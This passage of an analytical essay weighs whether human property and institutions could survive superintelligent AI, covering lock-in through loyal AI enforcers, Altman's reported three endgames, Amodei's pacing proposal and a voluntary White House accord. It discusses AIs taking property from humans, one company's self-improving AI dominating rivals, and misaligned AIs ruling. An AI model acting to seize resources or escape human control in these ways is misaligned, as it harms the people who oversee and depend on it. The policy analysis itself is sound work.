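The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees about wages. In remarks quoted in the summary, he argues that machines will always make some human work more valuable, though not the same work as before. He says people who are good at working with machines will become rich and pay others for personal services, such as those of a doctor who is more of a friend and motivational coach. According to the summary, though, once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run. Cowen could still be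 right about the services for which Imas expects customers to want a human.

Bostrom also expects that if new minds receive a share from a common pool, population will grow until resources run short, because selection would favour the minds that reproduce most. Requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources could prevent this. Spreading into space would only delay it because, as one member of the reading group points out, the volume that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. If the population doubled every year, both would grow about 1,000-fold in the first ten years, but after 20 years the population would have grown about 130 times as much as the volume.

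These predictions are useful because they don't depend on anyone's plans. Anyone who expects high wages in such a world has to explain what would stop employers from using the cheaper machine. But Bostrom's model assumes that property is secure, so it isn't evidence that property would stay secure. Another member of the group suggests that constant theft might keep redistributing resources, so the population might never reach the predicted limit. Economics can therefore predict what would happen under given institutions much better than it can predict which institutions will exist.

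### Predicting that an arrangement will not last

It may be easier to predict that an arrangement will fail than to predict what will replace it. We can be confident that a pencil balanced on its point will fall, but we can't say which way. Yudkowsky and Soares predict this kind of failure when they compare human ownership of a world full of superintelligences to a city ruled by mice.

At least one forecast of this type appears to have succeeded. In 2010 Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. His model multiplies three pressures: economic hardship among ordinary people, competition within the elite, and the weakness of the state. Unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extending the trend would have predicted the opposite. *The 2010 structural-demographic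 forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) reports that demonstrations and riots in the United States then became about ten times as frequent. It compares revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and fairly predictably but the event that releases it may be impossible to foresee.

However, the forecast may have been right for the wrong reasons. The theory attributes falling relative wages in the United States to an oversupply of workers. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, cites evidence that labour supply explains only about 11% of the variation in American wages between 1980 and 2016, while automation explains 63%. The theory also predicts that as relative wages decline, elite incomes will rise and then fall, but they kept rising. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found 35 works based mainly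 on this theory, of which only these two set out to test it.

Other forecasts of instability never get a proper test because their conditions are not met. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, predicted that major crises and wars would become more likely in Europe if the Cold War ended completely, with Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, American and British forces leaving Germany, and both military alliances dissolving. The Soviet forces left and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but American troops stayed in Germany and NATO expanded, so the later wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine neither confirm nor refute the prediction. Mearsheimer also expected a united Germany to reject the continuation of NATO as it then was, yet Germany is still a member, which suggests that a forecaster can see a real danger and still be wrong about how institutions will respond to it.

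The timing of upheavals is especially hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once enough others are rioting. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost the same. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argues that revolutions will keep surprising us because people hide what they think of their rulers, so no observer can measure how close a society is to revolt. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), which tested Kuran's theory with computer simulations, treats institutions as stable sets of expectations that can be reliable for a long time and then collapse suddenly. AIs might be able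 to read one another's intentions, but people watching from outside would still be unable to measure how close the AIs' society was to revolt.

Predicting that an arrangement will collapse avoids some of the doubts about detailed forecasts. Early accidents may decide how it collapses and what follows, but the prediction doesn't depend on those details. Vinge's point also has less force, because we can expect a much stronger player to win even if we don't know what moves it will make. But this holds only if we know what the player wants. Superintelligences that wanted people to keep their property could maintain a law that gave humans far more than humans could defend themselves.

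The folk theorem is a bigger problem for these predictions. Suppose the law leaves humans with 80% of the world's wealth and ten AIs with 2% each. Together the AIs could take everything. But if one broke the law alone and the other nine punished it, it would lose its 2%. Each AI therefore does better to obey as long as it expects the others to enforce the law, so the arrangement can be stable even though its main beneficiaries are the weakest party. To predict that it will collapse, we must also assume that the AIs could agree on new rules and trust one another to keep them. Their greater strength does not prove that they could.

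Lucas's warning applies to this prediction too, because most examples of strong groups taking property from weak ones involve people, and AIs may behave differently. But the prediction depends on fewer facts about human nature than a forecast of em family life does. It requires mainly that AIs want resources, can take them with little effort and have little to fear from doing so, and it fails if any of these is false.

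Forecasts should also account for how often things stay the same. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, 77% of the border questions and 88% of the nuclear ones saw no change over 25 years, although the researchers had picked cases where change seemed possible. "This will not last" is therefore a poor forecast unless there is a specific reason for it. Without a date, it is also almost impossible to prove wrong, like the old prediction that weather forecasts would become reliable. A better version would be that humans will lose most of their property within 20 years of AIs becoming able to run the economy and enforce agreements without humans.

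Expecting human property to survive is also a prediction, and it has to hold every year. If an institution has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 63% chance of failing within a century. The forecasters in the 25-year study tended to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. The yearly risk could fall the longer an institution lasts, or rise as AIs become more capable.

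## How to plan when institutions may fail or become permanent

If nobody can foresee which institutions will survive among superintelligences, it is risky to rely on only one. But in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could preserve an institution's goals and enforce them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. If they are right, the survival of some institutions may be predictable, and perhaps people should build the right institution once and make it permanent.

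### How an institution could last for millions of years

Most states have fallen because outsiders invaded, because leaders died and their successors wanted something else, or because soldiers and police stopped obeying. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, fell to invading armies after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI could remove all of these causes without being superintelligent, as long as it could do any task as well and as cheaply as a person.

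The institution would first need to preserve its goals. It could store a whole mind that understands its purpose and consult it about each new problem, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. Copying protects the stored mind from random damage. Suppose each copy of some data has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, and each check restores whatever most copies agree on. The chance of losing the original at each check is about 0.03% with three copies and less than one in a billion with eleven. If the copies are spread around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack can destroy them all.

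An AI that runs an economy has to learn, and learning could change its values even if the original mind is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original, explain the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agree. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones. If a risk of changing values remained, the institution could forbid certain philosophical questions or even halt technological progress.

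It would also have to defeat challengers. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which makes it a singleton. Loyal AIs would do all the essential work, so no strike or mutiny could bring it down. They would also stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Surveillance on this scale would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about six times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, and much lighter surveillance would probably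 be enough.

A dominant government could become permanent gradually. It might first invest enough to last a few decades, and then use that time to make itself more stable. With a steady 1% risk of failure each year, it would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it instead cut that risk tenfold every 30 years, it would have about a 72% chance of never failing. Its leaders might also want stability for selfish reasons, since fast-moving AI could bring many wars and revolutions within one human lifetime.

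### What could stop it

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is possible, not what is likely. To set up a dominant institution, most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree, or one power would have to defeat the rest. Somebody would also have to solve alignment. This might be easier than usual, because the institution could ban more capable AIs and take its time studying the ones it used. If alignment failed, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AIs would rule, not that ordinary politics would return.

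They are confident about storing goals and defeating challengers, but less so about keeping AIs loyal, because they cannot rule out every way values might change. They also worry that one cyberattack could bring down a centralised world where a decentralised one would have survived. All minds that think hard enough about ethics might also reach similar conclusions, in which case an institution could preserve other values only by refusing to think hard about ethics. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

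Copies that vote on decisions may give less protection than copies that store data, because voting corrects random errors but not errors that all the copies share. Supervisors who have not seen the same evidence might notice a shared error, but they might also mistake a sensible response to new facts for disloyalty.

Even if Finnveden and colleagues are right about all of this, the future social order is no easier to predict. They define lock-in as an event that leaves far fewer likely outcomes for some important feature of the future that was uncertain until then. A social order can therefore be hard to predict before lock-in and hard to change afterward, like the share of red balls in the urn, which depends on the first few draws.

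The argument also doesn't suggest that today's property law will last. It applies to an institution with loyal AI enforcers and no rivals, whereas property law has rivals and lacks such enforcers. Someone powerful enough to lock in human property rights could lock in something else instead.

### Testing a plan that relies on an institution

A plan that relies on an institution needs answers to three questions. What must stay true for the institution to work? Who would enforce its rules against the strongest party? What happens if it fails? Suppose, for example, that people plan to live on dividends from shares in companies run by AIs. At least five things must stay true:

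- Courts can enforce judgments against the companies.
- Shareholders can tell whether the AIs are cheating them.
- New AI owners don't dilute human holdings too far.
- Governments don't seize the shares or tax them away.
- No AI or state becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else.

If each of the five assumptions has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The plan would probably fail even though each assumption is likely to hold.

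But the assumptions are probably not independent, because a state that seized total power could break all five at once. In the table, each assumption still has an 80% chance of holding, but the chance that all five hold depends on how they are related.

| How the assumptions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| A 10% chance of a shock that breaks all five, otherwise independent | 50% |
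| All hold or all fail together | 80% |

The chance can also be lower than 33%, because one assumption may hold for the same reason that another fails. A government strong enough to make the courts reliable may also be strong enough to seize the shares. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five assumptions always fails, so the plan never works.

Backups help most if they don't share the plan's weaknesses. Suppose the five assumptions are independent, each holds 80% of the time, and a public pension has a 50% chance of supporting people if the dividends fail. People then have a 66% chance of having an income, which falls to 56% if the pension also depends on the courts. If each assumption instead had its own independent backup that worked 80% of the time, the plan would succeed 82% of the time.

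The 80% must also apply to a stated period, because the risk of failure adds up over the years. So it matters a great deal whether an institution must last indefinitely or only through a transition.

None of this is a reason to abandon property law or sell one's shares. A plan with a one-in-three chance of working may be the best available, and people who own shares can still support other protections. Giving up those protections because people own shares would be a mistake.

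### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described to staff three ways the race to build superintelligence could end. The news site The Information published the story on 19 October, citing people familiar with the meeting, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*.

The first is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the use of nuclear energy. It would audit the most powerful AI systems before release and track the world's use of computing power. Altman favoured this option, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). The "Demis plan", named after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, would bring the leading developers into a joint organisation like CERN, the European physics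 laboratory. In the "Eliezer plan", named after Yudkowsky, one company's AI improves itself until the company is powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. In practice this might mean cutting off rivals' supply of chips. Altman called this outcome "terrible" and said he included it only for completeness. OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support.

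**An inspection agency** would have to last for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system in secret, which may be forever. It would need the cooperation of every country that builds advanced AI, including China, as Inc. Russia points out in its account of the meeting. Dangerous projects would also have to stay large enough to find. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules based on features such as the computing power used in training can quickly go out of date. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, an agency would have to lower its computing threshold 16-fold in two years to keep catching equally capable systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead, but that would work only while small developers can't build equally dangerous systems. Member states would have to enforce the agency's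 rules, and they might not learn that the agency had failed until a hidden project succeeded.

**A joint project** could be temporary, since its main purpose would be to build superintelligence without a race. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a project controlling superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. Its members could enforce its rules only while they were stronger than the project. Control over chips could partly make up for losing that advantage. Even if other members ignored the project's charter, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion because they hold important parts of the chip supply chain.

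**One dominant company** would need no cooperation from its rivals, so this outcome may rest on the fewest assumptions. Its dominance could also last indefinitely. But no outsider could enforce limits on the company, and if its leaders or its AI had bad aims, nobody could correct them. A plan that is more likely to work can therefore be worse if its failure would be much harder to repair.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

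Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is mainly concerned with the transition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a US law with five parts:

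- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed companies would test models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

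Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay if older models keep doing research during the waits. Anthropic has separately delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), this helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

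The plan depends on the law passing in time, and Amodei himself said in June that legislation moves very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

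The law also has to be hard to evade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that companies could game the risk reports and that the tests would lack enforcement. Evaluators inside the companies might help, and Amodei wants them to be permanent. China would also have to stay behind, which Amodei hopes to ensure with stricter export controls.

Unlike a joint project, the waiting period would not hand power to anyone, so people could still try something else if it failed early. Some critics want a permanent ban instead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the danger of moving too fast, but it would have to hold in every country for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence.

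### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

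The accord therefore works only while each company considers it worthwhile. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. If each of the six companies independently has a 95% chance of keeping its commitments each year, the chance that all six keep them is 74% over one year and 40% over three. Companies that haven't signed could also build dangerous systems.

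These odds would be unacceptable for a permanent safeguard, but the accord only has to last until something stronger replaces it. It allows for this by including a suggestion that its measures could become law. The main danger is that politicians may treat the accord as a reason not to pass such a law.

### Whether caution leads to paralysis

Someone who applied this test to every proposal might never find one good enough, and would do nothing while developers carried on. Karnofsky (2024) describes a similar dilemma in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*. Rules written too early may be badly designed, but a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. Karnofsky suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products.

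An institution that probably won't last can still be worth building. One with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. It would be nearly useless as permanent protection for humans, but it could protect them well during a five-year transition.

What happens in those five years may decide who holds power afterwards. Forethought argues that the rules of the project that builds superintelligence could settle the balance of power indefinitely. A temporary agreement that keeps any one company from controlling that project can therefore have effects that outlast it. Waiting for a perfect institution also has a downside, because in Sytsma's simulations, acting early generally worked better against a widening lead.

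Temporary rules can also entrench the companies that already lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Infobae, Meta and Nvidia object that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Meta and Nvidia have an obvious interest in saying so, but even a short-lived rule could do lasting harm if it kept competitors out while the leaders extended their lead.

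### Keeping choices reversible

One way to limit such harm is to make new institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the dead should not bind the living. Forethought recommends expiry dates for major new laws, especially on questions nobody yet understands well, such as what rights AIs should have. If AI speeds up history, 19 years may be far too long, so a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a set amount of computation.

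Expiry dates can also make an agreement easier to reach. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because these first terms were temporary. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

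But an expiry date favours whoever is strongest when it arrives. If a law that protects human property lapses after 20 years, humans may have to ask much more powerful AIs to renew it. A fixed date could also undermine the trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for, because AIs would have less reason to respect an arrangement that was about to end. Expiry therefore suits grants of power, such as a company's licence to run a joint project, better than it suits basic protections. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that some permanent rules may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values.

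The case for delay is strongest for resources in space, because a claim to most of the sun's energy would be hard to reverse. The sun should last for another 7 or 8 billion years, so waiting ten years would give up only about a billionth of that time.

Forethought suggests that countries ban large claims in space for now, or require international approval for them. The rules could be written to take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% the size of the Earth's. Governments might accept such rules now because most of them consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely in the next few decades. For the same reason, they may not bother to negotiate. The United States currently takes a very permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space.

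A country or company with a large enough lead could ignore a treaty on space, as it could any other institution. Other countries would therefore need to agree on the rules, and on how to detect and stop violations, while they could still prevent a launch.
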